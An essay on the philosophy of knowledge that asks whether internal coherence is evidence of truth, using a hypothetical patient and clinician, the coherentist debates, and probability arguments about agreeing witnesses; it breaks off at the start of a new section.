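# Rival belief systems that are equally coherent, and whether internal consistency is evidence of accuracy

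## The problem of two coherent accounts that contradict each other

Two belief systems can each be coherent and still contradict each other. A belief system is the set of things a person or a language model (a program that generates text) holds true, together with the links of support between them. It is coherent when its beliefs support or explain one another. The contradiction is a problem for coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, this is a minority position among epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasons for belief. But people often rely on a similar idea. They trust a witness whose story is consistent, and they are inclined to trust a language model that gives the same answer every time.

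### A patient and his clinician

In a hypothetical case, a man believes that his neighbours broadcast messages into his flat at night. His clinician believes that he hears voices with no source outside him. They agree on four observations but explain each one differently.

| What both accept | What the patient believes | What the clinician believes |
|---|---|---|
| He hears speech at night | The neighbours broadcast messages into the flat | He hallucinates the speech, and nobody broadcasts anything |
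| Visitors hear nothing | The neighbours aim the sound so that it reaches only him | Other people cannot hear a hallucinated voice |
| A recorder by the bed stays silent | The neighbours tampered with the recorder | There was no sound in the room to record |
| The neighbours deny it | They are lying to stay out of trouble | They are telling the truth |

Each holds a fifth belief that connects the other four. The patient thinks the neighbours want him out of the building, which gives them a motive for the broadcasts, the tampering and the lies. The clinician thinks a hallucinated voice can seem to come from outside the head, so a sensible man who heard one would look for the speaker.

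A man could hear voices and also have malicious neighbours. The contradiction is between "the neighbours broadcast messages into the flat" and "nobody broadcasts anything". Both claims might also be false. Suppose the man sleeps with his hearing aid in, and it picks up the induction loop that a deaf neighbour uses to listen to late television. Visitors and an ordinary recorder would pick up nothing, and the neighbours would honestly deny sending him messages.

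The patient's beliefs resemble some in real reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes a writer who heard voices and concluded that other people were planting them to ruin the writer's life. It also quotes the case of a woman who believed her neighbours were part of a plot to keep her from a man she thought loved her. Clinical evidence is needed to establish whether real delusions are as coherent as the constructed one.

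In "The Maniac," a chapter of *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton imagines a man who says that others are conspiring against him. One can reply only that they all deny it, but conspirators would deny it too. "His explanation covers the facts as much as yours," Chesterton writes. He has no doubt that the man is wrong, but admits that it is harder than one expects to say exactly where.

### Four things that go by the name of consistency

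To call the patient "consistent" could mean at least four different things.

The weakest requirement is consistency, which means that all the beliefs could be true together. Both columns of the table meet it. The patient's beliefs would be inconsistent if he also believed that no neighbour had ever set foot near the recorder or interfered with it from a distance. But even unrelated beliefs can be consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs don't conflict, but they don't support each other either, so the set is neither coherent nor incoherent.

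Consistency can be very hard to verify, even though it is a weak standard. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a truth table for 138 beliefs, which lists every combination of true and false among them. The table has 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A machine that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years.

To be coherent, beliefs must not only be consistent but also support or explain one another. Philosophers have not settled how much support is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* compares several definitions using three beliefs about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. A. C. Ewing required each member of a coherent set to follow logically from the rest. The robbery set fails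 this test, since a gun and a deposit do not entail that John was there. It passes C. I. Lewis's test, which required only that the rest, taken as true, raise the probability of each member. The patient's set also passes Lewis's test, because if the neighbours want him gone, broadcast at night and lie about it, they are more likely to have tampered with the recorder too.

Laurence BonJour's 1985 definition of coherence requires a system of beliefs to be free of contradiction. A system gains coherence from the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs, and loses it if the system splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained. BonJour did not say how to weigh these factors against each other, so if one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, it is unclear which is more coherent overall.

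Probabilistic coherence requires degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability. A patient who is 95 percent sure of the broadcasts must give 5 percent to their absence, and a clinician who puts the broadcasts at 2 percent must give 98 percent to their absence. Both are coherent, even though they strongly disagree. The patient would be incoherent if he were 60 percent sure that the neighbours broadcast and 80 percent sure that they broadcast and tampered with the recorder, because the second claim includes the first and cannot be more probable.

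A person can be probabilistically coherent and hold contradictory beliefs. The standard example is the preface paradox. A historian has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but she also knows that historians make mistakes, so she believes the book contains at least one. These beliefs cannot all be true. Yet suppose the book makes 300 claims, she is 99 percent sure of each, and she treats the chances of error as independent. The probability that all 300 are true is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so she should be about 95 percent sure that the book contains a mistake.

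Sample agreement is a measure used for language models, which can give different answers to the same question when asked again. It is the share of the repeated answers that agree. If a model answers "yes" eight times out of ten when a user asks whether a loudspeaker can be audible to only one person in a room, the sample agreement is 80 percent. The machine-learning literature calls this self-consistency, an unfortunate name because it is easily confused with the absence of contradiction. A model might say "yes" ten times out of ten and then contradict that answer when asked a closely related question. The nearest human equivalent is to ask the patient and the clinician about the patient's neighbours on ten successive mornings. Both would score 100 percent, even though their accounts contradict each other.

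### What a contradiction proves

Someone who finds a contradiction in a set of beliefs can conclude, without investigating further, that at least one of them is false. If the patient believes both that the neighbours tampered with the recorder and that nobody did, one of those beliefs is wrong. The contradiction does not show which belief is false, or that many are. If the historian's book contains a single mistake, then 300 of her 301 beliefs are true, including her belief that the book contains a mistake, but the set is still inconsistent.

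The absence of contradiction does not show that any belief in a set is true. If five statements are logically independent, a person can accept or reject each without contradiction, which makes 2⁵ = 32 consistent sets of beliefs. One of these sets is entirely true, and one is entirely false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a consistent set of false beliefs, in which "I am a coffee cup" fits with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

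Requiring beliefs to support each other would rule out most of the 32 sets, but false beliefs can support each other too. Locke thought this was the usual way for careful people to go wrong. In *Of the Conduct of the Understanding* (1706), he held that people are seldom misled by their reasoning itself, and that their errors come from the principles they start from. If the patient's neighbours really were malicious, most of what he goes on to say would be reasonable.

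### The alternative systems objection

Philosophers have turned this into a standard argument against coherentism, called the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system, there can be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. If coherence were enough to justify a belief, the patient would be justified in believing in the broadcasts and the clinician would be justified in denying them. Since at most one of two contradictory systems can be entirely true, coherence alone could not indicate which one to believe. Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for an epistemology course, applies the objection to single beliefs, stating that for almost any belief there is presumably a coherent system that contains it and an equally coherent one that contains its negation.

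Putting "not" in front of every belief is not enough to produce such a rival, as Hauptli (2013) points out in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*. Denying each of the patient's five beliefs leaves the speech at night unexplained. A real rival needs its own explanations, which the clinician has, and so does anyone who suspects the hearing aid. "Equally coherent" is also imprecise, because there is no agreed way to measure coherence, but most philosophers do not expect the objection to depend on the exact definition. BonJour, who had built the most elaborate defence against the objection, conceded in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) that "indefinitely many other competing coherent systems" remained, and gave up coherentism.

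The related isolation objection is that a system could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world it is supposed to describe. The Harvard University handout illustrates it with "Magic Feldman", an imaginary man who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs are coherent, so are Magic Feldman's, even though he believes he is in the middle of a game while seeing and feeling what a philosophy professor does.

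John Locke raised this problem against his own account of knowledge in *Of the Reality of Knowledge*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that knowledge consists in perceiving how ideas agree or disagree with one another. His imagined critic objects that, by this rule, the visions of an enthusiast (at the time, someone who claimed private inspiration from God) are as certain as the reasoning of a sober man. Locke thought he could answer the objection, but he granted that if the mind perceives only its own ideas, it needs some way to know that they agree with things.

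Some philosophers would call both the patient and the clinician justified, each given their other beliefs. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether anyone is broadcasting.

### Bias and scatter

Repeating a question does not help as much as one might hope, for the same reason that repeated weighing does not correct a biased scale. If someone weighs a 70 kg load three times on a bathroom scale and gets 72.0, 72.1 and 71.9 kg, the average is 72.0 kg, which is still 2 kg too high. The error combines a bias of 2 kg, which is the same every time, with a scatter of about 0.1 kg, which varies between readings.

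Each reading is the sum of the true weight, the bias and a random error. Subtracting one reading from another cancels the true weight and the bias, leaving only the difference between the two random errors. Someone who has only the readings can therefore measure the scatter but cannot detect the bias. A thousand more weighings would settle the average more firmly on 72.0.

A second scale reads 69, 70 and 71 kg for the same load. Its readings vary ten times as much, but each is closer to the true weight. An owner who judged the two scales only by how closely their repeated readings agree would keep the less accurate one. Finding the bias requires an independent check, such as a known weight or a scale without the same fault.

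Sample agreement measures scatter in this sense, and so does the patient's steady answer over ten mornings. Coherence differs because beliefs that support one another are not repeated readings of one quantity. The comparison still holds when a single mistaken premise has shaped many beliefs, because they then fit each other for the same reason that 72.0 fits 72.1.

### Ways of deciding between them

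One could look for a contradiction within one of the systems. Suppose the patient says that the neighbours must be at home to work the equipment, that they spent all of August abroad, and that the messages came every night in August. The great attraction of this method is that he can see that these claims can't all be true without accepting anything the clinician believes. But he can make his account consistent again, perhaps by deciding that the neighbours only pretended to leave. And even if his account did fail, that wouldn't show that the clinician's was correct, because the hearing aid could still explain the messages.

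Evidence that both the patient and the clinician accept is more promising, provided that their accounts lead to different expectations. The silent recorder doesn't meet this condition because both can explain the silence, although the patient's explanation is a rescue hypothesis, an added assumption that lets a belief system absorb evidence against it. A night in a hotel that a third person picks at random an hour before bedtime might be a better test. The patient should expect quiet there, while the clinician may expect the voices to continue. Both would have to state their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, he could say afterwards that the neighbours followed him, and she could say that a change of surroundings sometimes quietens voices.

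Often, one side instead wins by a standard the other does not accept. The clinician might appeal to the glossary of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American psychiatric handbook, which defines a delusion partly as a false belief that someone maintains despite what almost everyone else believes. The patient can answer that almost no one else has slept in his flat. The diagnosis would not settle the question about the neighbours either, because delusions can happen to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the delusion that one's spouse is unfaithful.

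She might do better to point out that her one hypothesis covers everything in the table, while he needs a separate assumption for the visitors, the recorder and the denials. If he also prefers economical explanations, his account does worse by a standard they share. If he doesn't, she is applying only her own standard, even if it is a good one. The same goes for Chesterton's complaint that the madman's explanation is as complete as the sane one but not so large. The madman may never have cared how large an explanation is, and he can admit that his is small and still believe it.

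## What philosophers have proposed to decide between coherent systems

Philosophers first used the alternative systems objection against the coherence theory of truth. *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) defines this as the view that a proposition is true because it coheres with "some specified set of propositions". Coherentism is a weaker claim, about justification rather than truth, but the objection applies to both.

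### Bishop Stubbs and the fairy tale

Bertrand Russell's *What Is Truth?* (1906) reviewed *The Nature of Truth* by Harold Joachim, a follower of Hegel. Russell objected that one can imagine worlds quite different from ours and just as coherent. He still thought coherence invaluable as a test, but said that people who use it always start from some nucleus of beliefs, accepted at least partly for other reasons, and ask what fits with it.

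Russell's best-known example comes from "The Monistic Theory of Truth", an essay in his *Philosophical Essays* (1910). The example concerns William Stubbs, a historian and bishop who was not hanged. A follower of Joachim would say that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" is false because it clashes with what we know. Russell answered that the sentence could fit into a coherent whole of false propositions, as it might in a novel. To reject that whole, Joachim's follower has to say that the other propositions are false too, in the ordinary sense of "false" that his theory was supposed to explain.

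Joachim had argued that there could be only one coherent whole of experience. Russell thought this relied on an ambiguity in the word "experience", since picturing the bishop hanging from the gallows is also an experience. If Joachim meant only the apprehension of what is really so, he assumed the notion of truth he set out to define. Similarly, the patient certainly experiences speech at night, but the dispute is about whether anyone is speaking.

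In *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Candlish and Damnjanovic doubt that any of the philosophers usually called "coherence theorists" held what is now called the coherence theory. But something close to it appeared in the 1930s in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid science of metaphysics. Two of its members, Otto Neurath and Moritz Schlick, disagreed about protocol sentences, which record who observed what and when. The anthology *Logical Positivism* reprints both sides.

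Neurath held that scientists may throw out any sentence, including protocols. He imagined a scholar, Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird. Science can't keep both sentences, and neither has special authority. Neurath compared the procedure to a sorting machine that rings a bell when someone drops in a sentence that contradicts the rest. Someone must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine, no matter whose sentence it was.

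Schlick replied in 1934 that, on this view, a fairy tale is as true as a chemistry textbook if it doesn't contradict itself. The storyteller could set the tale on a distant star, where no observation could conflict with it, or set it on Earth and demand that everyone else revise their beliefs to fit. Schlick considered adding a rule that scientists give up whichever sentences require the least change elsewhere. But they would first have to decide which sentences to consider, and to exclude jokes and lies they would have to ask where each sentence came from. Once they had sorted the sentences by origin, he thought, they would have little use for the rule.

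Schlick would trust his own present observations even if every book and teacher contradicted them, and would regard everybody else as "dreaming fools". The patient could adopt the same policy, trusting what he hears and regarding his visitors as the fools. Schlick could fairly point out that "the neighbours are broadcasting" is a hypothesis that goes beyond anything the patient observes, but the same is true of "nobody is broadcasting".

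### What Hempel conceded

The young Carl Hempel took Neurath's side. He held that, of the many consistent sets of protocol sentences, the true one is the set that "the scientists of our culture circle" have in fact adopted. This concedes the objection's main premise, that nothing inside a system shows that it is the true one. Hempel instead identifies the true system by a historical fact about some people.

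A. J. Ayer, whose reply is also in *Logical Positivism*, argued that Hempel's appeal to the system scientists accept is circular. We trust scientists partly because we believe that they report their observations accurately, so we can't define accuracy as whatever scientists report. Hempel had tried to avoid talk of facts by treating the claim that scientists accept a system as one more sentence in that system. Ayer pointed out that many incompatible systems could each contain the sentence "scientists accept only this system". We would have to observe what scientists accept to learn which of these sentences is true. If that observation is allowed, we could also use observation to check other claims directly, such as whether there is a loudspeaker.

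The patient would also object to how this theory treats dissenters. As Ayer described it, the majority override the few people who produce inconvenient protocols, treating them as bad observers, liars or, "in extreme cases, mad". Russell objected in 1940 that the theory would let the police determine empirical truth. In *Selected Philosophical Essays*, a volume of Hempel's papers, the editor, Jeffrey, reports that Hempel still found it excruciating to recall these articles twenty years after writing them. Jeffrey thinks that Hempel and Neurath had confused truth with confirmation, which Rudolf Carnap distinguished in 1935. Carnap added that confirming a statement requires both making an observation and comparing statements with one another, and he warned against neglecting observation. Most later proposals try to include observation in a theory of coherence.

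### Beliefs that nobody inferred

The Observation Requirement in BonJour's 1985 theory says that a justified system must contain "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person finds himself holding without having inferred them, such as the belief that a dog is barking. The system must also contain reasons for thinking that beliefs of that kind are usually true. For instance, a person can trust his hearing because what he seemed to hear in the past was generally there.

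That alone would not connect the system to the world. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, quotes BonJour's demand that a theory of justification include some argument that people who follow it are likely to reach the truth. BonJour argued that spontaneous beliefs keep arriving, and any of them could upset the system. If it still stays coherent and stable over the long run, he thought the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world that causes those beliefs.

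The hanged bishop does badly by this standard, since nobody spontaneously comes to believe in the hanging. The patient does much better, because "Someone is speaking" is as spontaneous as a belief can be and his hearing has a good record. BonJour could reply that visitors and recorders will eventually force the patient to make so many repairs to his account that it is no longer coherent. That may happen, but if he believes that the neighbours can always hide the equipment in time, this one belief explains future visits as well as past ones. His system will then be extremely stable, but for the bad reason that nothing could count against it.

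BonJour came to think the theory had a deeper fault, which Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, explains by separating two readings of the Observation Requirement. On one reading, people need only believe that some of their beliefs come from observation, and a fantasist can believe that. On the other, some of their beliefs must really come from observation, which excludes the fantasist but means that justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs. BonJour had tried to exclude invented systems by requiring that someone actually hold and use the system. He later saw that this relied on people's direct awareness of their own beliefs, which a coherentist isn't entitled to assume.

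### Some credibility to begin with

In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that coherence needs some support from outside the system. He held that whatever we seem to remember is at least slightly credible because we seem to remember it, and that agreement among such memories can then make them highly credible. He compared them to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. BonJour replied that independent witnesses need no initial credibility for their agreement to be evidence. The dispute depends on a calculation in probability theory.

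Van Cleve argues in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* that we need some assurance that reports or memories actually occur before their agreement can count for much, and that the agreement itself can't supply this assurance. Agreement among witnesses is impressive only if there really are witnesses. If we had reason to think that their trial was taking place in a dream or a novel, the agreement would count for little.

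Van Cleve, drawing on Russell, finds a similar gap in the links between beliefs. Suppose someone remembers seeing a skunk last night, remembers smelling one, and now finds the rubbish bin knocked over. These beliefs support one another only given some rough generalisations about what skunks smell like and what they do to bins. People learn such generalisations from remembered cases. If memories provided no evidence until they cohered, nobody could learn the generalisations that make them cohere. The coherentist could answer that memory and coherence support beliefs whether or not anyone knows that they obtain. Van Cleve accepts this as an option, but it abandons pure coherentism for externalism, the view that facts a person is unaware of can help turn his beliefs into knowledge.

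Lewis's condition rules out novels. It is less helpful in deciding between the patient and the clinician, and may even favour the patient at first. If the way things seem lends a belief some credibility, then "someone out there is speaking" has a little, because the voice seems to him to come from outside, while "I am hallucinating" has none. His belief that someone tampered with the recorder also starts with none, since he has no apparent memory of anyone touching it. Everything then depends on how the beliefs fit together, which is the question Lewis's condition was supposed to help with.

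### The choice as a calculation

Paul Thagard proposed a way to work out which propositions fit together best in "Explanatory Coherence" (1989) and then, with Karsten Verbeurgt, in "Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction" (1998). One accepts or rejects each proposition in a set. A positive link joins two propositions if one helps to explain the other, and accepting both or rejecting both satisfies it. A negative link joins two propositions that contradict each other or offer competing explanations of the same thing, and accepting one and rejecting the other satisfies it. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent set of choices satisfies the greatest total weight.

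Five propositions are enough to try this on the patient and the clinician:

- Speech: he hears speech at night.
- Silence: the recorder stays silent.
- Broadcast: the neighbours broadcast messages into the flat.
- Tampering: the neighbours tampered with the recorder.
- Hallucination: he hallucinates the speech, and nobody broadcasts anything.

The patient rejects only Hallucination. The clinician rejects Broadcast and Tampering.

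| Link | Why it holds | Weight | Patient | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast with Speech | Broadcasts would explain the speech | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucination with Speech | A hallucination would explain it too | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampering with Silence | A disabled recorder records nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucination with Silence | There was no sound to record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broadcast with Tampering | Broadcasters have a motive to tamper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
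| Broadcast against Hallucination | They contradict each other | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tampering against Hallucination | They compete to explain the silence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The clinician satisfies the fifth link because she rejects both propositions. The contradiction has a weight of 2 because, at a weight of 1, someone who accepted all five propositions would score as well as she does.

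The patient's and the clinician's choices therefore tie at 6. Of the 32 ways to accept or reject the five propositions, eight score 6. The other six come from taking the patient's or the clinician's choices and changing the verdict on Speech, on Silence or on both. Someone who agrees with the patient about the three hypotheses but rejects Speech loses the link between Speech and Broadcast, but gains the link between Speech and Hallucination because he rejects both. Rejecting Silence also loses one link and gains another. A man could therefore believe that the neighbours broadcast every night and sabotaged the recorder, that he hears nothing, and that the recorder did pick something up, and by this measure he would be exactly as coherent as the clinician.

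Thagard's principle of data priority gives propositions that describe observations some weight simply for being accepted. If Speech and Silence each earn 1 point this way, the patient's and the clinician's scores both rise to 8, and no other choice scores more than 7. The principle therefore rules out people who deny the observations, but it can't decide between the patient and the clinician, who both accept them.

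The patient ties with the clinician only because of the proposition Tampering. Without it and its links, the clinician scores 6 and the patient at most 5, whether he accepts or denies the recorder's silence. Data priority makes the difference in this smaller set, because without that principle a patient who denied the silence would tie with the clinician at 4. Under data priority, then, a rival who has to deny an observation loses until he thinks of a rescue hypothesis that explains it.

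Thagard also proposed a simplicity rule, which weakens the links when an explanation needs several hypotheses at once. If only the link between Tampering and Silence were halved, the clinician would win by 8 to 7.5, but the patient may not accept this standard either. The method is also hard to apply to large sets of propositions. Each added proposition doubles the number of choices, and Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that no known fast method is guaranteed to find the best one in a large set.

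Data priority also adds something to coherence, because Speech gets its extra point for where it came from, regardless of its links to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most influential coherence theorists give some such special role to beliefs close to experience. It adds that other philosophers often classify the resulting theories as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs only if they already have some support.

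### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

Donald Davidson held in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1986) that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. He thought an experience, such as a pain or a patch of red, can cause a belief but can't justify it, because an experience isn't a claim. He looked for some ground other than experience for trusting coherence.

Davidson's argument starts from the way people interpret one another. Suppose a traveller who is hearing a language for the first time tries to work out what a speaker believes by watching what prompts him to agree to a sentence. If he agrees when it rains and not otherwise, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. In simple cases like this, Davidson argued, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. An interpreter who concluded that the speaker was wrong about nearly everything would only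 have shown that she had misunderstood him. Davidson inferred that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and that there is therefore a presumption in favour of a belief that coheres with the rest.

If the argument works, it rules out any rival system whose beliefs are all false, so Magic Feldman could not exist. Critics have objected with the case of a woman who lived an ordinary life until last night, when scientists moved her brain into a vat and connected it to a computer. Her words still mean what they meant yesterday, so a great many of her beliefs about her present surroundings are false.

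Even setting that case aside, Davidson's conclusion is too general to settle the dispute in the flat. The patient and the clinician agree that flats have walls, that recorders record sound and that neighbours can lie. They have to agree on thousands of such things to be arguing about the same neighbours. Most of what each believes is true, but what either believes about the broadcasts could easily be an exception. Davidson's argument also depends on more than coherence, because it relies on the causes of beliefs to tie them to the world.

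### Haack's crossword

Susan Haack agreed with Davidson that experiences don't stand in logical relations to beliefs, but denied that this makes experiences irrelevant to justification. In her view, how justified someone is depends on both what he believes and why he believes it, and a man believes there is a dog in the room partly because it looks to him as if there is one. She compared justification to solving a crossword, with experience as the clues and other beliefs as the entries already filled in. A solver trusts an entry more if it answers its clue and also fits the words that cross it.

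In Haack's theory, how justified a belief is depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure the person's reasons are independently of that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence he has considered. She describes an experience by what would normally cause it, so the patient is in the state of someone who hears people talking nearby, and this counts as evidence in his favour.

The second condition counts against him. He believes the neighbours tampered with the recorder because they were broadcasting and it recorded nothing, and the silent recorder doesn't make him doubt the broadcasts because he believes they tampered with it. If he sets the broadcasts aside, he has no reason left to believe in the tampering, whereas the clinician can set the hallucination aside and still have the evidence that the visitors heard nothing and the recorder is silent. This is the first proposal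 that distinguishes their accounts without counting how many people agree or assigning weights. It doesn't show that she is right, though, and someone who took the third condition seriously would also want to check his hearing aid.

BonJour complained that Haack never explains how a raw experience comes to support any particular belief. She describes the patient's experience as the sort that speech would normally cause, but it is unclear what entitles him to that description. Haack answered that she was setting out the standards people already use, which assume that we normally perceive the things around us. She admitted that if an evil demon controlled our experiences, these standards would no longer indicate what is true, but neither would anything else. The patient is in a similar position on a smaller scale. If the clinician is right, the patient's experience of voices isn't caused by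 speech around him, and he can't tell that from how the voices sound.

A crossword can also have two solutions. On 5 November 1996, the day of the American presidential election, the *New York Times* printed one by Jeremiah Farrell that asked for the lead story in the next day's newspaper. Both CLINTON ELECTED and BOB DOLE ELECTED fitted, because each of the seven clues that crossed the winner's name had two good answers. The black Halloween animal, for example, could be a CAT or a BAT. Solvers could not tell from the grid which solution was right, but they could find out from the next morning's newspaper.

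### Rivals that fit all the evidence

W. V. Quine considered whether observation might never settle some ties between theories. In "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World" (1975), he supposed that two theories could imply exactly the same observations and still contradict each other. He excluded trivial examples. If a printer swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics book, the result would contradict the original as worded, but any reader could translate it back. Quine ended up endorsing only a modest claim, that our theory of the world is bound to have equivalent rivals that we would see no way to translate into our own if we discovered them.

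Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991) that what scientists can observe changes as they invent instruments. A theory also needs further assumptions to yield predictions, and scientists keep revising those assumptions. Two theories that imply the same observations today may therefore stop being equivalent in ten years, when a laboratory can measure something they differ about. The patient's and the clinician's beliefs are hardly equivalent even today, since the two should disagree about what will happen in a hotel.

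Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories could imply the same observations without being equally well supported, because evidence can support a hypothesis indirectly. In one of their examples, the theory of continental drift implies both that regions of the earth have had very different climates and that the magnetism of old rocks is aligned differently from that of new ones. Magnetic measurements support the theory and so lend some support to the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. Similarly, a clinician can draw on what doctors know about voices in other patients, although her belief about this patient implies nothing about them.

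It seems that no evidence could ever decide between some pairs of theories. Bas van Fraassen's example was Newton's mechanics with one sentence added, either that the centre of mass of the universe is at rest or that it moves at some constant speed. Newton's laws imply that no experiment with moving bodies could tell these apart. Laudan and Leplin could say that later physics might find another kind of test, or do away with the question. But a patient who believes that his neighbours can defeat every instrument anyone will ever build has similarly protected his theory from any future test, and it isn't obvious that Laudan and Leplin can do more than wait for something to change. They can say that his theory gets no indirect support from anything else we know, which is a good reason to prefer a rival theory if one already trusts the rest of what we know. Evidence against a rescue hypothesis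 can also be stronger or weaker, and representing that requires probabilities.

### Too little common ground

New evidence helps only people who agree on what counts as evidence. In notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some propositions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. A historian who checks the date of a battle takes it for granted that the earth existed a hundred years ago. She hasn't checked that, and could hardly do so, because any document she used would assume it. Van Cleve lists Wittgenstein among those who let a chain of reasons end in something that is itself unjustified. On this view, coherence with the hinges decides what each person should believe, but people with different hinges will get different answers. Some philosophers have suggested that delusions are hinges of this sort, and clinical cases can help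 test that suggestion.

Robert Fogelin argued in "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985) that giving reasons works when people share a background of beliefs and ways of settling questions. When the backgrounds themselves clash, he held, giving reasons doesn't work, and people can only try to persuade each other by other means. Richard Feldman objected that a rational response is always available, because a person who finds no good reason to prefer his own side can suspend judgment. That would resolve the disagreement in a way, but someone whose decision depended on the answer would still not know what to do.

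People can also be too quick to call a disagreement deep. The patient put a recorder by his bed, so he presumably considered it a fair test at the time. He rejected it only after it picked up nothing. If he would accept some other test, he and the clinician have more in common than it seems from their arguments.

The most tolerant view is permissivism, which holds that the same evidence can make two incompatible conclusions rational. Its opponents defend uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to any claim. Permissivists point to jurors and palaeontologists who seem to study the same evidence with equal care and still disagree. One explanation is that people can reasonably differ over whether it is worse to miss a truth or to believe something false, and those who worry more about missing a truth will believe on less evidence.

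Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) attacks the view that the same evidence can rationally support opposite beliefs. Suppose the evidence in a trial makes it equally rational for a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty or that he isn't. She could study the evidence for weeks, or she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, her belief will be rational. White asks why she should then expect weeks of study to be any better at finding the truth.

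Miriam Schoenfield answered in "Permission to Believe" (2014) that people have their own standards for weighing evidence, and think those standards more likely than not to lead them to the truth. The juror doesn't think that of the pill, so this seems a good answer to White. But the clinician and the patient can each use it to explain why they trust their own reading of the silent recorder, so permissivism does little to help decide who is right about the flat.

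## When agreement between reports raises the probability of truth

Lewis and BonJour both held that agreement can make independent reports credible even if the witnesses are unreliable, provided each report is some evidence on its own. Lewis reasoned that there are so many possible false stories that the witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance. He and BonJour disagreed about whether agreement can make reports credible if each is worth nothing on its own.

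BonJour thought that enough agreement, even among worthless reports, would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a passage in which BonJour extended this claim to witnesses known to be habitual liars. Whether BonJour is right depends on what "independent" and "worth nothing" mean.

### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let A be the claim that Smith committed a robbery. E₁ is the first witness's report that he did, and E₂ is the second witness's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the dispute as three conditions, in which the vertical line means "given":

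- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).
- Nonfoundationalism: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- Coherence justification: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

Conditional independence means that if someone already knows whether Smith did it, hearing the first witness's report doesn't help them predict the second. Nonfoundationalism means that neither report alone changes the probability that Smith did it. Coherence justification means that the two reports together raise that probability.

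BonJour needs all three to hold at once. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that they can't, provided that none of the probabilities is 0 or 1:

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E₁) = P(A) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁). Nonfoundationalism makes the left side equal to P(A), so P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁).
2. P(E₁) is a weighted average of P(E₁ | A) and P(E₁ | not-A). If one of two numbers equals their average, so does the other. The first witness is therefore exactly as likely to accuse Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and the same goes for the second.
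3. By conditional independence, the probability of both reports given A is P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A), and given not-A it is P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | not-A). By step 2, these products are equal.
4. Since the pair of reports is equally likely either way, P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

If each witness is worthless in the sense of the theorem, adding more witnesses makes no difference. In Roche's example, ten suspects each have a 10 percent chance of being the criminal, and twenty witnesses all name Smith. If all twenty are worthless in this sense, the probability that Smith did it is still 10 percent.

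This is hard to believe, because twenty liars with nine innocent people to choose from would hardly ever agree. Roche quotes Tomoji Shogenji's answer in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, which is that worthless witnesses are also very unlikely to be truthful. Suppose that each witness either always names the criminal or always names an innocent suspect at random. A worthless witness must then be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. She names Smith with probability 1/10 if he is guilty, and with the same probability, 9/10 × 1/9, if he is innocent.

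For three such witnesses, the chance that all are truthful is 1 in 1,000. The chance that all are liars is 729 in 1,000, and if Smith is innocent, the chance that three liars all pick him is 1 in 729. Multiplying these last two chances gives 1 in 1,000, so the coincidence is as unlikely as having three honest witnesses.

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) extends the theorem to beliefs that cohere without repeating one another, like those about Van Cleve's skunk. This addresses the possible objection that coherent beliefs rarely have the same content. If one witness says that Robert has a gun and another says that he is a professional criminal, and the reports are independent and each worthless as evidence, they do not change the probability that both claims are true.

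### Reports that are slightly credible

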